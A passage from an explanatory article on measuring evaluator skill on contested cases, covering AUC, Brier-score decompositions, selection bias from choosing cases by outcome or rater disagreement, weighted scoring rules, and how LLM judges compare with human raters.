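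Even this well-chosen range shows a gap of only 0.06, compared with 0.30 on the contested questions alone. The range compares contested non-events with all the events, and both forecasters gave 72% of those events a probability of 90%. It also selects thresholds rather than cases, so if another forecaster gave contested questions high probabilities, those questions would affect a different part of the curve.

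### What AUC ignores

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. If Ben halved all his forecasts, his AUC would still be 0.896, but his Brier score would worsen from 0.104 to 0.203. His 90% forecasts on 40 questions would become 45%, and an employer who trusted them would expect 18 of those events to happen, when 36 did.

AUC also doesn't account for the consequences of errors. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that swapping a no case with a yes case ranked just below it raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. But a clinic with ten free appointments would gain much more from such a swap near tenth place than near the bottom of the list.

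When yes cases are rare, researchers often recommend using the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUC. This curve plots the share of yes verdicts that are right against the hit rate. McDermott and colleagues show that the measure gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, whether or not those mistakes do more harm, and that it can favour groups in which yes cases are more common. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved the measure. The changes mainly helped the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic of two versions of the simulation, they made AUC worse in the other group. Someone who chose evaluators by this measure might similarly neglect skill in a contested stratum with few yes cases.

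If we know that missing an event is k times as bad as a false alarm, someone with calibrated probabilities should say yes to anything above 1/(1 + k), which is 10% if k is 9. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every such threshold. The area under this plot, called a Murphy curve, equals the Brier score. In their solar flare data, the US agency's forecasts have a lower loss than the Korean agency's at every threshold, so the US forecasts are better for every user. When two curves cross, which forecasts are better depends on k.

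### Yates's slope

The Brier score has a second decomposition, which measures discrimination directly. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, starts from a general fact: the average squared difference between two quantities equals the squared difference between their averages, plus both variances, minus twice their covariance. Applied to forecasts and outcomes, with b for the base rate, this gives

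Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average forecast − b)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is easier to understand through the slope, which is the average forecast when the event happens minus the average forecast when it doesn't. The slope is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who can't tell the cases apart. The covariance equals slope × b(1 − b). Part of the variance of the forecasts, slope² × b(1 − b), is the minimum needed to produce that slope. Yates treats the rest as excess, and we can call it scatter. Collecting the terms gives

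Brier score = b(1 − b)(1 − slope)² + (average forecast − b)² + scatter.

Yates asked 38 students and academics in Michigan to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them. These are the results of the best forecaster, one near the median and the worst, along with those of someone who always gave the home team a 65% chance:

| | Slope | Bias squared | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
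| Best | 0.280 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Near the median | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.243 |
| Worst | −0.075 | 0.014 | 0.092 | 0.369 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 |

The best forecaster had more bias and far more scatter than the one near the median, but a much higher slope. The worst forecaster's forecasts varied a lot in response to things unrelated to who won. Only nine of the 38 people beat the constant forecast of 65%, and the average slope was 0.074.

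People in the study moved their forecasts towards 50% when they felt they knew little about the teams. Yet their ratings of their own knowledge were almost unrelated to their scores. A researcher who used one amateur's 50% forecasts to pick out contested questions would thus find the questions on which that person felt ignorant, which may not be the hard ones.

For a calibrated forecaster, the slope equals the Brier skill score, so on the contested questions Ana's slope is zero and Ben's is 0.36. Unlike AUC, the slope depends on the forecasts' values as well as their order, so halving Ben's forecasts would halve his slope.

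### Discrimination and resolution

Resolution and discrimination both describe how well an evaluator separates cases, and writers often use the words interchangeably, but we calculate them differently. For resolution, we group the cases by forecast and compare how often the event happened in each group. For discrimination, we group the cases by outcome and compare the forecasts.

Resolution can give a completely different result from the slope and AUC. Yates imagines a market analyst who only says that a share has a 20% or a 70% chance of rising. The price rises every time the analyst says 20% and never when the analyst says 70%. Resolution is perfect, because the same outcome always follows each forecast. But the slope is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and AUC is zero. Yates points out that an investor could make a fortune by doing the opposite of what the forecasts suggest. The investor would first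 have to notice the reversal, which shows in the slope and AUC but not in resolution.

The base rate also affects them differently. Take the evaluator with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and suppose both rates stay the same as yes cases become rarer:

| | 50% yes cases | 5% yes cases |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Share of yes verdicts that are right | 80% | 17% |
| Share of no verdicts that are wrong | 20% | 1.3% |
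| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Resolution / uncertainty | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Discrimination is the better measure for comparing evaluators who faced different base rates. For someone deciding what to do after a verdict, the share of such verdicts that are right is more useful, and that share depends on the base rate.

### Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia

All the measures above need the right answer for every case, but a decision often hides it. Once a doctor has given a patient antibiotics for pneumonia, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had the disease. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate skill from threshold even when some of these answers are missing.

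Chan and colleagues used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share who were sent home without that diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

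The diagnosis rate was 8.9% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 12.3% for one at the 90th. The corresponding miss rates were 0.2% and 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which differences in threshold alone can't explain. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, they would lie on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases.

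Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, with the same number of pneumonia cases in each group. One diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients and misses 5 cases, while the other diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. The second radiologist catches 10 fewer cases but makes 30 more diagnoses, and so must make 40 more false diagnoses. A difference in threshold could not explain why the second radiologist both misses more cases and makes more false diagnoses. Chan and colleagues use this reasoning to rank pairs of radiologists without knowing which diagnoses were false.

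Many pairs can't be ranked this way, so they also fitted a model much like signal detection theory. In the model, each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when it exceeds a threshold. The signal's correlation with the true condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These figures depend on the model, which assumes that every missed case eventually shows clear symptoms. Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases, a finding that doesn't depend on the model and that held at hospitals where the patients assigned to different radiologists were most alike.

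In the model, the average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis. Because a miss is so much worse, less skilled radiologists, who are less certain which patients are sick, are right to use a lower threshold for diagnosis. A hospital that saw only the diagnosis rates might tell everyone to diagnose the same share of patients. Chan and colleagues estimate that such a rule could leave patients worse off, because the least skilled radiologists would have to send home more people they were unsure about. Improving the radiologists' skill would do much more good.

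## How selecting the contested cases can mislead

When an analyst calculates any of these measures on contested cases alone, the result depends on how the analyst chose the cases. A bad selection rule can make a skilled evaluator look worse than an unskilled one, even if the score is sound and every reference answer is correct.

### Selecting by outcome

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial as an example of how people tend to judge forecasters only after something extreme has happened. Judging forecasters this way makes always predicting disaster a good strategy.

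Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. An extremist also knows it but always adds 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. A third forecaster doesn't know it and always states the long-run average.

| | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
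|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist wins on the largest outcomes because those outcomes are partly luck. They average about 2.06, of which only a third comes from the predictable part. The perfect forecasts for these cases therefore average 0.69, about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average 3.19, about 1.1 too high. The extremist does far worse on the other 95% of cases, but the selection excludes them.

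The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because a good forecaster then correctly predicts most of the extreme ones. It is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as they usually are on contested questions.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, the best over the whole period let both its parameters and the size of economic shocks change over time. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model ranked first. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill.

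Human forecasters show the pattern too. In the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, according to a study by Denrell and Fang that Lerch and colleagues cite.

A researcher looking for hard questions can make this mistake by keeping only the ones that a prediction market got wrong. Suppose a market gives a probability of 80% on each of 100 questions, and 80 of the events happen. A contrarian forecaster gives 20% on each.

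| Brier score | All 100 questions | The 20 the market got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Contrarian | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The contrarian has no special insight and would do much better by copying the market, but still wins easily on the supposedly hard questions. UmpScorecards would have a similar problem if it graded umpires only on the types of pitch that most umpires get wrong, because an umpire could do well by calling the opposite of what he saw. UmpScorecards avoids this by scoring every pitch and adjusting for difficulty.

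### Why the score stops being proper

Selecting by outcome is an extreme case of giving some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose a question counts with weight u if the event happens and weight v if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a Brier score of

uq(1 − p)² + v(1 − q)p².

Now define

Q = uq / [uq + v(1 − q)].

Dividing the expected score by uq + v(1 − q), which doesn't depend on p, gives

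Q(1 − p)² + (1 − Q)p².

This is the ordinary expected Brier score of someone who believes Q, so the best report is Q instead of q. Q equals q only if the weights are equal or the forecaster is certain. If an event counts nine times as much as a non-event, someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance should report 50%. If only events count, the best report is always 100%.

The same happens with forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of values, such as amounts of rain. Lerch and colleagues explain that the forecaster's best strategy is to multiply the probability they believe each value has by that value's weight, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster who knows the weights can therefore calculate exactly how much to exaggerate.

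### Weighted scoring rules

Statisticians have designed scores that emphasise extreme values without rewarding exaggeration. The main idea is to put the weight on the question instead of the answer. A full forecast of tomorrow's rainfall contains a probability for every threshold, such as the chance of at most 10 mm or at most 50 mm. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds. Its weighted version is

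∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise, and w(z) is the weight on threshold z.

Someone who cares about floods can set the weight w to zero for thresholds below 50 mm. The score remains proper because it is a sum of Brier scores with weights that don't depend on the outcome. Dry days still count, so a forecaster who predicts a flood every day will do badly. When only thresholds above 1.64 have weight, the extremist in the simulation scores 0.575 and the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 (lower is better).

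Another method scores only the cases in which the outcome falls in the region of interest, but first rescales the forecast's probabilities within that region to add up to 1. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, prove that this works with any proper score. With floods, for example, the method scores only the forecast of depth given that a flood has occurred, so a forecaster does best to report their honest belief about that depth and gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of a flood.

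*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) points out that this method ignores the predicted chance of the extreme event. A forecaster who gave a flood a 1% chance could get the same score as one who gave it 90%, if they agreed on how deep a flood would be. Holzmann and Klar show how to fix this by adding a proper score, calculated on every case, for predicting whether the outcome will fall in the region.

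Weighted scores can't make up for a lack of extreme cases. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance each day. There is a 37% chance that 100 days will pass without one. If that happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% every day will beat one who correctly said 1%. Lerch and colleagues found this effect at very high thresholds, where the weighted scores increasingly favoured whichever forecast assigned less probability to extreme values. More generally, weighted scores weren't consistently better than ordinary ones at showing which of two forecasts was closer to the truth.

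Holzmann and Klar reply that this simulation gave weighting little chance to help, because the competing forecasts were all correct outside the region of interest. Weighting is useful when a forecast is good inside the region and poor elsewhere. An insurer that cares only about floods might reasonably want such a forecast, even though an ordinary score could rank it low. Allen takes a middle position, arguing that weighted scores may detect fewer differences between forecasts, but that the ones they do detect are easier to interpret.

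Neither approach helps much with contested yes-or-no questions. Such a question has no range of values to emphasise, so weighting its thresholds only multiplies the Brier score by a constant. The analyst has to emphasise some questions over others instead, which is safe only if the analyst chooses them without using the answers.

### Selecting by what the forecaster already knows

Choosing questions is safe if the choice depends only on information the forecaster has when making the forecast. The proof uses the same formula that showed the Brier score is proper. Let q be the forecaster's belief given that information, and let s be 1 if the question counts and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected contribution to the total score is

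s × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The forecaster does best by reporting q if s is 1, and the report makes no difference if s is 0. Honestly reporting q is therefore the best strategy on every question, and so for the total. Dividing the total by the number of selected questions doesn't change the best strategy, because the forecasts don't affect that number.

The proof works only if selecting a question reveals nothing new about its answer, so that q is still the right probability once we know the question was selected. This is true of a random draw and of rules based on a question's topic, its closing date or a crowd forecast that everyone could see.

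The rule for selecting contested cases must not use the forecaster's own stated probability. If only forecasts between 30% and 70% counted, a forecaster who believed 50% could say 75% to keep a difficult question out of the average. Analysts can still group finished forecasts by stated probability to check calibration, as in Murphy's identity. Lerch and colleagues consider this safe because a calibrated forecaster should be calibrated in every group.

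Weather forecasters have applied the same principle to ensembles, which are sets of model runs that show a range of possible weather. In a reliable ensemble, the actual weather behaves like one more run. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020) show in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence* that this remains true when forecasts are grouped by information available at forecast time, such as earlier observations or a separate forecast issued alongside the ensemble.

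In a calibrated ensemble forecast, the actual value is equally likely to take any rank among the runs. This stops being true if the analyst sorts the forecasts by the average of their runs. An unusually high average is partly luck in the draw of runs, so the actual value will tend to fall below most of the runs. *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables* (Bellier, Zin and Bontron, 2017) proposes a graphical test for such artefacts and shows that sorting by the observed weather makes even calibrated ensembles look miscalibrated.

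### When the crowd forecast is hidden

A crowd forecast near 50% is a natural sign that a question is contested, but using it can be unfair to forecasters who couldn't see it. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 100 questions and 90 of the events happen. A better-informed crowd divides the same questions into two groups:

| Crowd's forecast | Questions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 80 | 78 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 |

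An analyst who keeps only the 20 contested questions will find that the forecaster gave a 90% chance to events that happened 60% of the time. The forecaster looks badly overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated on all 100 questions. On the 20 contested questions, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.33, while someone who says 60% every time scores 0.24. On all 100, the forecaster scores 0.09 and the other person 0.18.

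The poor score on the 20 questions shows that the forecaster lacked information the crowd had. But it isn't evidence of overconfidence, and a forecaster who knew about the rule would have a reason to move every forecast towards 60%.

The simplest remedy is to tell forecasters which questions are contested before they answer. The selection then becomes part of what they know, and the proof applies again. Showing them the crowd forecast also works, but they can then copy it, so their skill is better measured by how much they improve on it.

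Selecting questions by market prices from after the forecasts were due can also mislead. If forecasts are due in January and the analyst selects questions priced near 50% in June, those prices will reflect five months of news. Many of the selected questions will have looked nearly settled in January, and forecasters who were rightly confident then will seem overconfident.

### Selecting by disagreement among raters

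When researchers select cases on which human raters disagree, they often compare an AI judge with the same raters on those cases, which gives the judge an unfair advantage.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, studied this with several collections of human labels. One of them, MNLI, has about 10,000 pairs of sentences, and five people labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many people chose the most common label. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement among the people with agreement between the model Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority.

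| People who chose the most common label | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with the majority about as well as people agree with each other. But it does clearly worse on the pairs where everyone agreed. This doesn't show in the overall result because the model appears to do well on the disputed pairs. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in people's preferences between chatbots. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

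A simulation by Elangovan and colleagues shows why the model's lead on disputed cases proves little. They gave each case two artificial human labels, then added a labeller that chose at random. If the labels are yes and no, and we keep only the cases on which the two humans disagree, the humans never agree with each other, while the random labeller always matches one of them and so agrees with each about half the time. Alpha is about −1 between the humans and about zero between the random labeller and either human. The random labeller appears to beat people because selecting these cases makes human agreement as low as possible.

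The unanimous cases have the opposite bias. Human agreement on them is perfect by definition, so a judge could match it only by being right every time, and even a sixth person would probably fall short. The table therefore exaggerates the model's weakness on clear cases as well as its strength on disputed ones.

### Comparing distributions of ratings

Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't treat the majority or median label as the right answer. It sorts the cases into bins by their median human rating. Within each bin, it compares the distribution of all the human ratings, P, with the distribution of all the judge's ratings, J, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

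JS = ½ Σ P(r) log₂[P(r)/M(r)] + ½ Σ J(r) log₂[J(r)/M(r)].

r runs over the possible ratings, and M is the average of P and J. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if half of the human ratings in a bin are 3 and half are 4, a judge with the same mix has a divergence of 0, and a judge that always gives a 3 has a divergence of 0.31. The final score is the average divergence over the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each.

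This measure doesn't penalise people for disagreeing, but it can miss errors on individual cases. A judge could give the right mix of 3s and 4s to the wrong summaries and still have a divergence of 0. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting agreement on the clear cases too.

The measure also depends on how the analyst selects the cases. When the model Mistral Large rated the coherence of summaries, its divergence was 0.69 where all three experts agreed and 0.30 where all three differed. Part of this gap comes from how the measure is calculated, because unanimous ratings in a bin all have the same value, so any variation in the judge's ratings increases the divergence.

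### Putting a person in the judge's place

If selection gives an AI judge an unfair lead, it should give a person in the same position a similar one. He et al. tested this with 1,163 short descriptions of Java and Python code. Three people had rated each description from 1 to 5 on how adequately it covered the code. The researchers called a description disputed if all three ratings differed, as they did for 23 Java descriptions and 68 Python ones.

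On these descriptions, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median human rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The corresponding figures for people were close to zero. The model's lead of 0.43 in both languages made it look far better than people at judging the most difficult cases.

He and colleagues then treated each of the three people in turn as the judge. The other two decided which descriptions were disputed and supplied the ratings for comparison.

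| Lead in alpha on disputed descriptions | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, compared with the same two people | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The person led by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had in the original comparison, and by more than the model did when both were compared with the same two people. Human raters are, on average, no better at this task than other human raters, so most or all of the lead must come from the selection. If two raters rated a description 2 and 4, a third rating will often be closer to the middle than the first two are to each other.

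A second source of unfairness is that researchers usually compare the judge with the median of several ratings but compare people with one another individually. This tends to favor the judge, because the median is less noisy than any one person's rating. He et al. correct for this with a matched baseline, leaving out each person in turn and measuring how well that person agrees with the median of the others. This works poorly with only three raters, because the median of the remaining two is still noisy.

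They had six raters for another set of 400 commit messages, which are notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. The raters scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change. On 200 messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. GPT-4's alpha with the median on these was 0.63, while alpha among the people was 0.40. Fairer comparisons removed almost all of the lead:

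| Comparison on disputed commit messages | GPT-4's lead in alpha |
|---|---|
| With agreement among individual people | 0.24 |
| With the matched baseline | 0.06 |
| With a split panel | 0.03 |
| With a person who had no part in selecting the messages | −0.04 |

For the split panel, three people decided which messages were disputed and the other three provided the ratings for comparison. There are 20 ways to choose the first three, and He and colleagues averaged the results over all of them. In the last comparison, five people selected the messages, and GPT-4 and the sixth person were each compared with the median of those five people's ratings. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the sixth person, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a lead of 0.03 for GPT-4 to a deficit of 0.12.

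GPT-4 therefore seems to be about as good as a single person at rating these disputed messages. That is respectable for an older model, but the original comparison suggested it was much better. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, had alphas of 0.50 to 0.56 on the same messages, just below the matched baseline of 0.57.

He and colleagues also checked the messages on which people agreed. When the unanimous messages were selected without using a person's own rating, that person's alpha with the others fell from 1 to 0.76. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, so its weakness on clear cases was real, though smaller than it had first appeared. A judge can match people on disputed messages and trail them on clear ones because the human standard is much lower on disputed messages.

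Even with these controls, judges are compared with a typical person, so a judge that noticed something most people miss could still score low. He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for disputed cases, and their summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, gives such cases little weight.

### Selecting one evaluator's mistakes

Developers often build difficult tests by collecting the cases that an existing model gets wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues examined this practice in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four sets of questions. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. They discarded the questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few questions qualified for removal.

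The remaining questions were much harder for nearly every model. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but none scored above 45% when Phang and colleagues used the strongest model as the filter (guessing would give about 33%). The models' scores were then so close together that small differences could change their order, and the ranking varied with the choice of filter. Human labellers had also disagreed on an unusually large share of the filtered questions, so the comparisons depended heavily on the least reliable labels.

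The test was particularly hard for the model used to filter the cases, and for others built from the same base model. These models were small by current standards, but the bias comes from how the developer selects the cases, so it would affect stronger models too.

The statistical cause is regression to the mean. When a result is partly luck, an unusually bad one tends to be followed by one closer to average. Suppose three equally skilled evaluators, A, B and C, judge 100 cases. Each has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 50% chance on the other 50, and their errors are independent. Here is their expected accuracy on different selections:

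| Cases kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A was wrong | 30 | 0% | 57% | 57% |
| A or B was wrong | 47 | 36% | 36% | 58% |

B and C score 57% instead of 70% on A's mistakes because those cases are harder on average. A scores zero because the selection also includes every case A got wrong through bad luck. If A judged the same 30 cases again, with luck independent of the first attempt, A would be right on 57% of them without having learned anything. Combining the mistakes of A and B treats those two alike but makes C look much better than both.

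This can easily mislead a developer who collects an AI judge's mistakes, retrains the judge and tests it on the same cases. The new version may fix many of the old mistakes while making as many new ones elsewhere. The developer should also test it on fresh cases of the same kind, including some that the old version would probably have got right. Calls that baseball players challenge have a milder form of this bias.

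To compare only A with B, it is fair to keep all the cases on which they disagreed, because cases that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference between them. But their accuracy on these cases doesn't show how good either one is, and C would again have an unfair advantage.

### Rules for a fair set of contested cases

- Choose the cases before anyone knows the outcomes, and tell forecasters which questions are contested before they answer.
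- If human disagreement defines the contested cases, use different people to select them and to provide the reference answers. He and colleagues' split panel needs at least six raters per case.
- Before concluding that an AI judge is better than people, put a person in its place and apply the same selection and scoring.
- Don't select cases by the mistakes of an evaluator under test or of a closely related model. If this is unavoidable, draw fresh cases of the same kind for the final comparison.
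- Keep a random sample of the cases that the rule leaves out. It can reveal confident mistakes that everyone shares, as well as evaluators who do well on contested cases by being contrary everywhere.

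## Skill when there is no single right answer

Even a fairly chosen set of contested cases will include some ambiguous ones. Suppose six of ten readers call an online comment toxic and the other four disagree. If none of them has made a mistake, we can't score an evaluator's verdict as simply right or wrong.

An evaluator might still show skill by giving the majority's verdict, by predicting how opinion divides, by recognising that the comment is ambiguous, or by giving the same verdict whenever the comment comes up. An evaluator can have one of these abilities without the others.

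### Matching the majority

Most benchmarks use the majority verdict as the reference answer. If six of ten readers call a comment toxic, an evaluator who calls it toxic gets full credit and one who doesn't gets none, just as if all ten readers had agreed. The main objection is that this ignores the four who disagreed.

Scoring people against the majority's answer also sets a standard that competent people can't meet. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about medical diagnosis. If three in five doctors give the majority's diagnosis, an expert can expect to match it on about 60 of 100 such cases and has practically no chance of matching it on 90. Asking a senior doctor to settle the disagreements doesn't help much, because that doctor's label is another expert opinion.

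Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed comparing an evaluator's verdicts with the opinions of individual people. Some disagreement is only noise, because people misread comments or click the wrong button, so the researchers first estimate each person's "primary label". This is the label the person would give most often if they rated the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

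They applied the method to 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw, a part of Google, had collected for training toxicity classifiers. Between four and ten people rated each comment, and the data include about 100,000 repeat ratings. Let f be the chance that a rating differs from the person's primary label. Two ratings by the same person disagree when exactly one of them differs from it, so

share of repeat ratings that disagree = 2f(1 − f).

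For comments that slightly more than half of the raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f 17.6%. Now take the comment that six of ten people called toxic, and let s be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". Then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f = 0.6,

which gives s = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65. Removing the noise changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement is real.

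Gordon and colleagues then tested an imaginary classifier that predicts every majority label correctly. Its AUC was 1 against the majority labels but 0.73 against people's primary labels. The best published classifier had a reported AUC of 0.95 against pooled labels, the usual measure. When they tested a real classifier of this kind, its AUC fell from 0.973 against pooled labels to 0.726 against primary labels.

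The imaginary classifier scores so low because it catches only 49.4% of "toxic" opinions. The rest are minority opinions about comments that most people find acceptable. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2.6%. For a classifier with only yes-or-no outputs, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which here is (0.494 + 0.974) / 2 = 0.734.

Gordon and colleagues describe this as the highest score any classifier could reach, which isn't quite right for AUC. Their imaginary classifier gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody finds toxic. A classifier that ranked the first comment as more toxic would have a higher AUC. But a website has to keep or remove each comment, and no decision can satisfy more people than the majority's.

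The size of the correction is also uncertain. Estimating the noise from patterns across raters instead of from repeat ratings gave an AUC of 0.81. In a check on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the AUC based on each person's most frequent label.

The majority label is a much better reference for some tasks than for others. A classifier that always predicts it would agree with 99.7% of primary labels on which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 91.1% on what a small photograph shows, and 62.6% on how credible an article is.

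### Matching the spread of opinion

An evaluator could instead predict how opinion will divide. We can apply the Brier score to this prediction by treating each reader's answer as a separate outcome. If 60% of readers call the comment toxic, an evaluator who predicted 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the best possible score for that comment, while one who predicted 100% scores 0.40. Because the Brier score is proper, evaluators do best by stating the share they expect.

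Gordon and colleagues object that predicting how readers split doesn't determine what the website should do. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split would get a perfect score, yet four in ten readers would still disagree if the website removed the comment. They also point out that the raw split includes noise, so a model that reproduces it exactly is partly predicting people's slips.

### Recognising ambiguity

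One person may also find two verdicts acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a survey makes such people pick one. Consider two comments:

| Share of readers | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept either | 0% | 100% |
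| Pick "toxic" when they must choose one | 50% | 50% |

Readers disagree sharply about the first comment and all agree that the second is ambiguous, but because they pick an answer to the second at random, their forced choices look identical for both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the first three rows from the last one unless the instructions say what to choose when both answers apply. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or, failing that, asking people to mark every rating they find acceptable.

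The format can change which AI judge a developer chooses. Suppose a website wants to remove any comment that at least half of readers would accept calling toxic. The figures for the two judges come from asking each of them many times:

| | Picks "toxic" | Picks "not toxic" but would also accept "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 18% | 58% |
| Judge A | 40% | 0% | 40% |
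| Judge B | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Judge A matches people's forced choices perfectly but would keep a comment that people would remove. Judge B matches those choices poorly but would correctly remove the comment.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model about every item ten times in both formats. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers instead compared decisions about which comments to remove, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. But on one task about whether one sentence implies another, the model that ranked first by the usual measure was also the best judge.

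These results show how much the format could matter, but not how much it does in practice, because the existing data contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. They varied the share of people who chose the negative answer but would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had found among the AI judges. When this share was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their own measure. Developers can check where their task falls with fairly little data, since having people rate 100 items in both formats was enough to get most of the benefit.

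Guerdan and colleagues let the people who use a judge decide how to treat ambiguous cases. A children's website might remove all comments that could reasonably be read as toxic, while a forum for political debate might keep them.

The main objection to rewarding evaluators for recognising ambiguity is that they could call everything ambiguous, so a test has to include clear cases too. It can then use Peirce's score, which here is the share of ambiguous cases called ambiguous (the hit rate) minus the share of clear cases called ambiguous (the false alarm rate). An evaluator who always says "ambiguous" gets zero because both rates are 100%.

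### Whose judgment should count

Any measure based on people's ratings depends on which people gave them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a dataset of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, had rated every summary on four qualities. Narayanan had the model Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and calculated these correlations:

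| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Factual consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

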